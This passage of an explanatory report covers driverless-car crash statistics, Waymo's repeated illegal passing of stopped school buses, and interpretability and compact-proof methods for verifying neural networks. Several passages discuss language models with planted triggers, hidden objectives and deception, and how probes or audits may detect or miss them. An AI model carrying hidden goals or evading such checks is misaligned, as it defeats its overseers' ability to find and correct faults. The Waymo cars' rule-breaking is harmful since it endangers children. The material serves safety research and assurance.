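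*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's analysis and covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent below the human benchmark, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. In the 2026 figures, the weakest result among the main crash types is for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. Front-to-rear collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

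*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an outside check. Researchers reviewed crash reports from several companies and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own figure. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

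IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage but can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. The federal data have also become less useful for minor crashes. Since June 2025, a company must report a scrape costing less than $1,000 if its car struck another vehicle, but not if another vehicle struck its car. Waymo says in its release notes (2025) that it stopped comparing property damage because no human benchmark has this asymmetry.

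### Deaths are still too rare to judge

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. By 2016, Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles.

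Waymo has now driven almost the required distance, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but Waymo's crash counts and the human death rate both include crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, Waymo's mileage would have involved about three deaths, and the difference between one and three could easily be due to chance. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and reports them only in combination with serious injuries.

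Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in their four main cities in the first half of 2026, and at that pace they would take more than 40 years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before the public used them. Waymo's mileage is consistent with that conclusion because the company accumulated it while running a public taxi service.

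### After an update or in a new city

Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools the versions because each alone would have too few crashes to analyse. The injury figures have stayed steady, with a reduction of 80 per cent after 7.1 million miles and 82 per cent now, so updates have not undone the improvement on average.

A single bad update could still go unnoticed. Suppose a new version runs for a month, or about 15 million miles, and makes serious-injury crashes ten times as likely. The expected number of such crashes that month is 1.7, and there is an 18 per cent chance of none. A tenfold rise in all injury crashes would be noticeable within days, because the fleet normally has about ten a month.

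Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 86 per cent fewer injury crashes and 94 per cent fewer airbag crashes than the local benchmark, both statistically significant. This is good evidence that the average record carried over, but the evidence on serious injuries is much weaker. By June 2026 the cars had had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, with a 15 per cent chance of having none.

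None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record can't support a claim about winters elsewhere. Rare conditions such as floods can matter even in a familiar city. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because on faster roads they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't safely cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A car that enters deep water can lose control, but flooded lanes are too rare to have much effect on a crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles.

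### Passing stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken this clear-cut rule.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025, citing media reports as the reason in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, referred to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused and said that a software update on 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

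On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had the corrective update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The affected software dates from a release on 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the defect.

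The incidents continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the message "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. As of March, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

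In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 cars, to assess whether the software fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, says the total is not public and includes Waymo's statement that its cars have had no citations since March 2026.

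The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The period after the fix is probably longer than the one before it, the fleet was driving more miles, and school districts were watching more closely. To tell whether the rate fell, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

### Why a good average doesn't show that a rule holds

The January incident adds nothing to Waymo's crash rate, because there was no crash. Even an incident that injured a child would hardly change the average. The contribution of school buses to injuries per mile is a product of three numbers:

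stopped buses met per mile × share of them passed illegally × injuries per illegal pass

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles and illegally passes one in 100 of them, and one illegal pass in 10,000 injures someone. Illegal passes would then cause 0.0001 injuries per million miles, while Waymo's rate for injury crashes of all kinds is 0.67 per million miles. If the car passed every stopped bus, the figure would rise to 0.01, which would still be too small to notice in the total. An injury rate therefore can't show whether the car obeys the rule. Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee a low injury rate either, since a car that always stops for buses could still hit cyclists.

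Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses is about relative performance. It may well be correct, given how many human drivers ignored the bus in January. But human drivers are a low standard for a rule that allows no exceptions. Even if the cars broke the rule half as often as human drivers do, a single violation would refute the claim that they never pass a stopped bus.

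In the January incident, the car had stopped and started moving again because of a remote assistant's answer. A proof about the car's perception network would not have covered that answer, because the assistant was part of the closed loop but outside the network.

### What authorities accept as assurance

No federal authority in the United States approves driving software before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a defect. The European Union requires prior approval under a 2022 regulation that combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests and reports from vehicles in service. Its indicative limit is one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, it would take 750 million miles without a death to support that figure from driving records alone.

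Several voluntary standards describe the evidence a manufacturer should produce. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a chip that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, which is how a perception network usually fails. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning, including the choice of training data. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case but sets no numerical pass mark.

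Aviation authorities are starting with less ambitious uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for networks that assist or work alongside people and whose weights stay fixed in service. The developer must define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and verify both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft. EASA accepts formal proofs as one of several kinds of evidence. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on proposed rules based on this approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that separates systems with fixed weights from those that keep learning in service. The agency favours gradual introduction, with experience from low-risk uses informing later approvals. For ACAS Xu, the aviation standard specifies the original rule table, not the neural networks.

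Most of these schemes call for an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument that divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. Waymo prepares one for its cars and later checks it against the crash record.

For the delivery vehicle, the main claim might be that it enters an occupied crossing at most once per million hours. If it meets two occupied crossings an hour, that is one entry per two million of them. The case could rest on four smaller claims:

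| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller brakes whenever b(t) is 0.001 or more | Proof for every value of b(t) |
| Braking from 30 km/h at 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops within 9 metres | Proof from the equations of motion |
| When someone is on the crossing, b(t) reaches 0.001 at least 9 metres away | Sampled tests |
| The brakes achieve 4 metres per second squared | Tests and service logs |

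The two proofs use none of the permitted risk, so the network and the brakes can split it equally, at one failure in four million occupied crossings each. Adding the two probabilities gives a valid upper bound on the total risk even if the same rain affects both. By the rule of three, each claim needs 12 million trials without a failure. The brakes could reach that number quickly because every hard stop tests them, but only an occupied crossing tests the network.

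Service logs can also show that a premise is false. If wet leaves reduce braking to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises from 8.7 to 11.6 metres. The operator then has to lower the speed limit or require earlier detection. If remote assistants can tell the vehicle to move, the safety case must also state how often they answer wrongly, with evidence from their records.

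## What interpretability experiments establish

An operating record can show how often the delivery vehicle brakes for pedestrians, but not whether its network detects the people or the flashing beacon beside them. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a network's outputs. Researchers work mainly with activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network processes an input.

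### Reading a belief and changing it

A probe is a small model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. Suppose engineers run the vehicle's network on 10,000 labelled images and record the activations a in one middle layer. They then fit weights w and a constant c so that w·a + c is high when someone is on the crossing and low otherwise. If the probe is also accurate on new images, the layer contains information about whether someone is on the crossing.

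A probe may detect pedestrians from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect a beacon instead, if the beacon flashes in every image with a pedestrian. A complex probe can also learn to detect pedestrians itself, just as a second pedestrian detector could from the camera's pixels. Researchers therefore prefer simple linear probes, and compare them with probes trained on random labels or on the activations of an untrained network.

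Knowing that a model contains certain information can be enough to build an alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector gave triggered prompts a higher score than normal ones more than 99 per cent of the time. Such a detector would make a useful alarm, but other researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, and misbehaviour that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

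To test whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they replace the activations of some part S with those from another input and measure the effect:

effect of S on x = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S replaced)

Here M is whatever output the engineers care about, such as the belief b. Suppose they run the network on a photograph of an occupied crossing but replace one layer's activations with those from a photograph of an empty crossing. If b falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the effect is 0.90, and the output depends on something in that layer, at least for this pair of photographs. If b doesn't change, the layer may still matter, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

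### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. They often find one by testing connections in turn and discarding those that make little difference. Two scores then measure how well the circuit S accounts for the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(network without S) / M(whole network)

sufficiency = M(S alone) / M(whole network)

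According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Circuits are easier to read if their parts have recognisable meanings, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

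a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with nearly every z equal to 0

Each entry dᵢ, called a feature, is a direction in activation space. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that give it a large zᵢ, which might all be images of bicycle wheels. Nothing guarantees that the features are the units the network computes with. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

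The autoencoder's approximation error matters most when someone claims that a mechanism is absent. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the autoencoder misses 10 per cent of its squared length. The missing part then has length √10, or about 3.2. If the next layer computes the score r by reading the activation along one direction of unit length, the missing part can change r by up to 3.2. The vehicle brakes when b is at least 0.001, which corresponds to a score of at least about −6.9. An engineer who studies only the features might calculate a score of −5 and conclude that the vehicle brakes, when the real score is −8.2 and it does not. The 10 per cent is also an average, and the error may be larger on unusual images.

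Attribution graphs have a similar weakness, because even a clear one describes a modified network, which can produce the same output as the original through different computations. Researchers make a graph by replacing some of the network's layers with sparse substitutes and tracing which features influence which others for a single prompt. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

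### Transformers that encode beliefs

A driving network has to estimate things it can't observe directly, such as whether someone is standing behind a van. Researchers can best study how networks represent such beliefs by using artificial data, because they can then calculate the correct belief.

A hidden Markov process has a state that changes at random and can't be seen, and the state determines how likely each visible symbol is. Suppose the vehicle puts the chance of an occupied crossing at 0.10, and that its detector raises an alarm at 90 per cent of occupied crossings and 20 per cent of empty ones. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

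(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.33

If a person is on the crossing, the probability that they are still there in the next image is 0.8. If the crossing is empty, the probability that someone has stepped onto it by then is 0.05. The belief that someone is on the crossing is then 0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.30, and a second alarm raises it to 0.66.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes without giving them the hidden states. In one process with three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. The correct beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle, and the mapped activations formed the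 same fractal. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs they had not used for the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, it disappeared.

Another process had 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

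Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and they did not test whether the networks used the beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, proposed a mechanism for computing the beliefs. Attention cannot apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time, because it processes all the symbols in parallel. They argued that it instead adds a separate correction for each past symbol, ignoring the others, and that a later step turns the sum into nearly the correct belief. For one process, their theory predicts that a symbol's weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step into the past. The trained network's attention weights closely matched this prediction. A theory that predicts learned weights is much better evidence of a mechanism than an accurate probe, though this one covers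 a single family of simple processes.

Later work added stricter controls. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on four-state processes whose symbols revealed the state clearly, moderately or barely. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78, respectively. But the probes did about as well on untrained transformers with random weights, and predicting the beliefs from only the last four symbols worked slightly better. So for these processes, an accurate probe is not evidence that training produced a belief.

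Patching was more informative. Abdullah X replaced an activation with the average activation for a chosen state and measured the output's distance from the correct prediction for that state, where 0 is a perfect match. When the symbols were clear, the right state's average reduced the distance from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong state's average increased it to 0.938. When the symbols revealed little, the distances were 0.0223 and 0.0228, so the choice of state made almost no difference. A sparse autoencoder did not make the states easier to recover in any of the three conditions.

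Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the experiment closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The active direction changed at random, but only to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text. A probe on this model explained 49 per cent of the variation in the correct belief about the active direction. On the same documents, the figure was 41 per cent for a control model trained on text in which any direction could follow any other. Most of the 49 per cent therefore comes from recognising the directions, and only about 8 points come from having learned how they change.

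The most direct evidence that a transformer uses its represented belief about a hidden cause comes from *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026). Changing that belief shifted the model's prediction of another unobserved variable by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

A real street has many hidden variables. If each of five pedestrians could be in ten places, a joint belief about their positions would need 99,999 numbers, while five separate beliefs would need 45. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers represent beliefs about independent factors separately, in directions at right angles to each other. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for different variables overlap in pretrained language models. If they overlap in a driving network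 too, an engineer who changes the network's belief about one pedestrian may also change its belief about another, which makes the experiment harder to interpret.

### Correct beliefs that don't reach the decision

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied beliefs and choices together in Gemma 2, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. To do well, it has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version, which had learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, agreed with that assistant's recommendation 84 per cent of the time. Another, which had learned from the users' true choices, agreed with it 69 per cent of the time. Guessing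 would give 33 per cent.

Probes recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from both the version trained on the Bayesian assistant and the version trained on true choices, though less accurately from the latter. Tsvilodub and colleagues then injected activations typical of a particular preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant scored 77 per cent on this test. The version trained on true choices scored 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the beliefs that probes could read from it had little influence on its recommendations.

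The first version also contained information that it did not appear to use. Probes could still read the belief in its upper layers, but patching those layers had no effect. Patching a single layer at a single token also had no effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to patch eight layers across more than 30 tokens to change the recommendation. If they had tried only narrow patches, they might have concluded that the belief did not affect the recommendation.

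Feeding the decoded beliefs into an exact calculation of the best flight raised agreement with the ideal assistant from 84 to 86 per cent for the first version and from 69 to 78 per cent for the second, so the second was making poor use of what it had inferred. A driving network could fail in the same way if its middle layers held an accurate belief about the crossing but its braking command barely depended on it, and testing the belief alone would not reveal this.

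### Game players and robots

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The agent had learned by trial and error, and nobody had programmed it to plan. They used probes to find concepts relevant to planning, watched plans form in the agent's activations, and then altered the plans to confirm that they affected its moves. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before a move. The agent's planning method resembles a search that works forwards and backwards in parallel. Together, these results make a good case that the agent plans, but they don't show that every move follows a plan.

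Robot policies are harder to study than language models. In September 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* found relatively little interpretability work on robotics. Vision-language-action models output movements instead of words, so their features are harder to name. Altering one activation changes where the robot moves and what its camera captures next, so researchers need a complete run to see the effect.

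Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the activations of the robot policy π0.5 during one task and injected them while the robot faced the scene for another. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the policy repeated the movements of the first task. In tests on a physical robot arm, the arm performed the injected task instead of the requested one in all 26 runs with one orientation and in 18 of 26 with another. It never performed that task without the injection or with a random one.

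These large effects help explain why such policies fail when a scene changes slightly, since a stored movement can override what the camera shows. The physical test is small. By the rule of three, even 26 successes out of 26 are compatible with a failure rate of about 11 per cent. Copying a whole set of activations also shows where the network holds the information that determines the movement, but not how the network computes it.

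Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on robots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ranked features by their connection to key moments in the path of the robot's hand. This ranking found the features with the strongest causal effects on the policy OpenVLA, and it also worked on π0.5. But how usable the features were depended on the architecture and on where in the network the researchers intervened, and strong interventions exposed safety problems.

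A reconstruction of a model's activations can have low error by the usual measure and still lose information critical to the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a finding by Grant and colleagues that averaging activations across token positions destroys this information while keeping the reconstruction error low.

In *Words in Motion*, Tas and Wagner (2025) examined motion transformers, which forecast how nearby cars and pedestrians will move. They found directions in the activations for features such as speed, and changed the forecasts by adding those directions. The experiments don't show what makes a self-driving vehicle brake, because they only concern predictions about other road users.

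### Finding one mechanism and ruling out others

Suppose the delivery vehicle's score r starts at −10. A person detector in the network adds 5 when someone is on the crossing, and a beacon detector adds 5 when the beacon flashes. The vehicle brakes at any score above −6.9. In the test images, the beacon flashes whenever someone crosses, so both detectors respond and raise the score to 0.

Removing either the person detector or the beacon detector gives a score of −5, and the vehicle still brakes. By the formulas above, each detector has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. An engineer who finds only the person detector can correctly report that it is enough to make the vehicle brake, but would be wrong to add that the beacon plays no part.

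Removing both detectors reveals the redundancy, but the engineer first has to think of trying that pair. A network with 300 components has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of circuit search are NP-hard or harder, and that some remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, like those for verification. Practical methods do find useful circuits, but with no guarantee of finding them all.

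Méloux and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the ambiguity in networks small enough to check exhaustively. For a tiny network that computes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found dozens of different circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Many of these circuits had hundreds of interpretations as logic gates. An explanation can therefore pass the usual tests without being the only one that does.

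Researchers doing careful work on larger networks have met the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues describe successive attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete.

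Some mechanisms never activate during testing. Suppose the vehicle's network also has a component that subtracts 10 from the score when a certain coat pattern appears. If no test image contains the pattern, the component always outputs 0, and removing it doesn't affect the results. The engineer's account of the two detectors would be complete for the test images, but the vehicle would drive into anyone wearing the coat. More experiments would reveal the component only if they happened to activate it. Someone who reads the weights might notice it, unless an attacker has hidden it with the cryptographic methods that make some planted behaviour undetectable.

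An engineer can show that no other mechanism can prevent braking only by bounding what the rest of the network can do on every input the claim covers. That bound requires a proof, because patching and probing test only a few of those inputs.

### A reliable test or one safeguard among several

Some researchers expect interpretability to become a dependable test for dangerous models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which compares the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's problems before release. The essay says Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. An exercise that Anthropic published in 2025 provides some evidence for this view. Researchers trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only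 team without access to the model's internals or training data. But the successful teams also used the training data and ordinary questioning, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took the opposing position in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argues that interpretability tools have too many errors and gaps to show that a model is not deceptive, and that better tools are unlikely to remove them all in time. Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring. Behavioural tests also have gaps, because a model might recognise them, so it is useful to add a method that fails in different ways.

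In 2025, Nanda's team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear probe on the model's raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, where probes that used sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, but in favour of linear probes, which also use the model's internals.

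The two positions are closer than they sound, because reliably detecting most problems would be a great achievement but would still fall short of a bright-line guarantee. The main disagreement is about how much the tools will improve, which existing experiments don't settle. Barez and colleagues write that the usefulness of interpretability for safety is still debated, and that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They recommend combining interpretability with behavioural tests, adversarial attacks and, where possible, formal verification.

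They also propose five dimensions for judging any claim about a mechanism. The last column of the table applies them to the claim that the delivery vehicle brakes because its network detects people.

| Dimension | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Compare each component's score with the change in b when engineers patch it |
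| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Count the occupied crossings at which they affect b |
| Stability | Does the result survive irrelevant changes? | Repeat the search with new random seeds and slightly shifted photographs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Remove them, run them alone, and check whether they also affect lane-keeping |
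| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask engineers to predict braking on new images, with and without it |

A claim could do well on all five tests in the table and still miss the coat pattern, because each test uses a sample of images. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations can fit all the available evidence even after extensive testing.

They emphasise the risk of false confidence. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and declares the model safe, although such a circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. Tools can also fail silently after deployment. For example, a monitor for a certain feature raises no alarm if the feature stops responding to the concept it used to track.

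Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state how much they examined and with which tools. In the vehicle's safety case, an engineer should therefore write, for example, "among the components with the highest 10 per cent of attribution scores on these 5,000 images, we found none that responds to the beacon" rather than "the network does not rely on the beacon".

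## Using knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove or estimate its behaviour

Checking every combination of inputs can take too long, but knowing how a network works can make a proof about all of them much shorter. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and someone notices that every neuron in its first layer gives all 20 the same weight. The output then depends only on how many inputs are 1, so a proof needs 21 runs, one for each possible count, instead of 1,048,576.

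If the weights are only nearly equal, the proof must also bound the effect of the differences. Patterns in trained networks usually hold only approximately, and bounding what they leave out is most of the difficulty.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on 151 small transformers trained from different random starts to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer and one attention head. On average, the models are right for 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

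They worked out how one model finds the largest number and confirmed that the other 150 work the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the weight the attention head gives it by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 12 times the weight of 48. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues turned this knowledge into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights and includes an argument that the bound is valid. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation uses the worst possible value.

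The longest strategy is brute force, which runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that the contributions of the four numbers are added together. Two different small numbers can't do more harm together than the more harmful of them would do if it appeared twice. So the strategy only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Taking the worst case over their order leaves fewer than 200,000 cases.

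Instead of considering three numbers at once, the other 100 strategies bound parts of the model separately and add the bounds. This can make the total bound too loose because it ignores how the parts are related. Suppose one part contributes −y and another y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1. The sum is z, which is never negative, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the second part's average over z, which is y + 0.05, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.05 and the second is at least −0.05, so the bound is 0. The table shows how much such details matter.

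| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Bound the parts separately, moving averages across | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the last number's direct effect on the output, with a specialised error bound | 2 million | 63.3% |
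| Simplify the same effect, with a standard error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The 95.31 per cent figure involves no sampling or confidence level, but it is a bound on average accuracy. It allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, while the models actually give about 13,000.

Using the mechanism saves more computation over brute force as the number of inputs grows. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For lists of 20, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The three-number strategy took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent. With numbers between 0 and 63, it proved 94.1 per cent for lists of 5 and 91.4 per cent for lists of 10.

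A compact proof also tests the explanation behind it. For one group of strategies, proofs of equal length established higher accuracy for models whose attention more closely followed the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. Wilson Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to show that both earlier explanations of networks trained on group operations were incomplete, because neither gave a useful bound.

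### Small errors that a proof must add up

In the models that pick the largest number, the attention weights come from a product of four matrices. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly all of that product. Its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next. To avoid the time needed to multiply out the matrices, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each one separately. They had to allow for the worst way the four small errors could combine, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the proof useless.

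The small effects that an explanation leaves out can add up to a large worst-case error, a problem called compounding structureless noise. Suppose engineers have explained most of the delivery vehicle's network and calculate a score r of 0 for a certain occupied crossing, well above the braking threshold of −6.9. The explanation omits 1,000 small effects, each of which can change r by up to 0.01. In the worst case they lower the score to −10, so the engineers can't prove that the vehicle brakes. If the effects were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total would have a standard deviation of at most 0.32, and the score would have to fall by more than 21 standard deviations to reach −6.9.

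To use the smaller figure in a proof, the engineers would have to show that the effects don't all add in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. The problem probably gets worse with depth, because each layer can enlarge the errors from the one before. Their models have a single layer and consist only of attention, and they say it is an open question whether the method can scale to larger ones.

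### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof must cover every way the parts of a network might interact, even by accident, and it is hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Treating the digits as random gives that estimate immediately, and few mathematicians doubt it.

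ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. Its heuristic explanations assume that quantities are independent unless someone has pointed out a connection, and they give a best guess about the network's behaviour instead of a bound.

Suppose the delivery vehicle fails to brake only if two detectors in its network, one for heads and one for legs, both miss a pedestrian. Each misses one pedestrian in 100. With no known connection between them, the estimate for both is

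0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

An engineer then discovers that both detectors rely on the same edge-finding neurons, which work badly for 2 per cent of pedestrians, mostly at dusk. In those cases each detector misses 40 per cent of the time. That accounts for 0.008 of each detector's 0.01, so in the remaining cases each misses about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the detectors are otherwise independent, the new estimate is

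0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

This is 32 times the original estimate, but a further discovery could lower it. We might find that when edges are faint, the head detector misses only people close to the vehicle, whose heads are near the top of the image, and the leg detector misses only people far away. The two detectors would then never miss the same person at dusk, and the estimate would fall to about 0.000004.

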